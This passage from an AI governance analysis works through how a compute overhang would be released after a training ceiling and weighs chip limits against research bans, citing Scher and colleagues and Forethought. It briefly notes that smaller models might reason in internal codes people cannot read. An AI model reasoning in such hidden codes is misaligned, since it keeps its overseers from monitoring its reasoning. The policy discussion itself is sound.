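Suppose a ceiling has left an overhang of two orders of magnitude, and the government wants to release it at one order of magnitude a year, close to the old trend. It keeps its limits on chip production and research, so the feasible frontier rises by only 0.25 orders of magnitude a year.

1. At the end of the ceiling, the feasible frontier is 2 orders of magnitude above the permitted one.
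2. After one year, the feasible frontier has risen to 2.25 and the permitted one to 1. The overhang is 1.25.
3. After two years, they stand at 2.5 and 2, and the overhang is 0.5.
4. The gap closes by 0.75 a year, so it disappears after 2 ÷ 0.75 = 2.7 years, with both frontiers at about 2.7.

A quarter of the capability released during that time comes from progress made after the ceiling ended. If the government had dropped its limits on chips and research along with the ceiling, the feasible frontier would have kept rising by 0.94 a year, and the release would have taken 33 years.

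| Years to release two orders of magnitude | Feasible frontier rises 0.25 a year | 0.5 a year | 0.94 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at 1 a year | 2.7 | 4 | 33 |
| Release at 1.5 a year | 1.6 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Release at 2 a year | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

In their draft, Scher and colleagues propose tools for other purposes that could also control such a release. Regulators could raise the cap on training runs in steps, add methods to the approved list one at a time, and gradually loosen restrictions on how fast chips may run.

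Methods are harder to release evenly than compute. Under a limit of one order of magnitude a year, a single advance as large as the transformer would use up about ten months' allowance. To keep to the schedule, regulators could cut the compute cap on training runs to about a seventh when they approved the method, then raise it again over the next ten months. But they would have to know in advance how much the method helps at full scale.

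A slow release also does nothing about a sudden collapse. In the example, companies would still have more than an order of magnitude in reserve a year after the ceiling ended.

### How much restriction is worth it?

Restrictions that prevent an overhang necessarily have drawbacks. Larsen and Dean point out that any rule that slows AI must take away some of the inputs to progress or make developers use them less efficiently. The table shows results from Whitfill and colleagues' model as restrictions are added one at a time to a two-year ceiling.

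| Rules in force | Overhang (orders of magnitude) | Main added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling only | 1.9 | No stronger models |
| Factories also stop adding to the stock of chips | 0.5 | Scarcer AI services and closely monitored factories |
| A research ban also stops three quarters of the remaining progress | 0.2 | Monitored researchers and slower improvements in efficiency |

The chip limit removes 1.4 orders of magnitude, and the research ban only another 0.3. Chips are also easier to police than research. According to Scher and colleagues, one company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and another, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Research takes place in many more organisations, and a ban would restrict what people may study, publish and teach.

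The case for a research ban is stronger if AI can do much of the research without more chips for experiments. Suppose efficiency gains let a company run ten times as many AI researchers each year on the same chips. Under the formula in which labour can replace experiments, algorithms would improve about fourfold a year, and the chip limit alone would leave an overhang of about 1.3.

Scher and colleagues accept serious drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. Their agreement would mean losing some benefits of AI, ending the American lead, risking that inspectors learn secrets, and creating powers that governments could abuse. They argue that an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule than the agreement does, because a handful of people could come to control superintelligence. Someone who thinks extinction and authoritarian rule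 are both unlikely would have much less reason to accept these drawbacks.

Forethought leans towards a different compromise, in which governments ban new chips and chip factories but let capability rise slowly through better software. Fewer methods would go unused, and there would be far less spare compute if the deal collapsed. The main drawback is that adding compute is probably a safer way to raise capability, because large models can write out their reasoning in ordinary language, whereas smaller ones might need to reason in internal codes that people can't read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but would start with the chip ban because it is easier to reverse. Governments can allow more chips later, but persuading countries to destroy chips they already own would be much harder.
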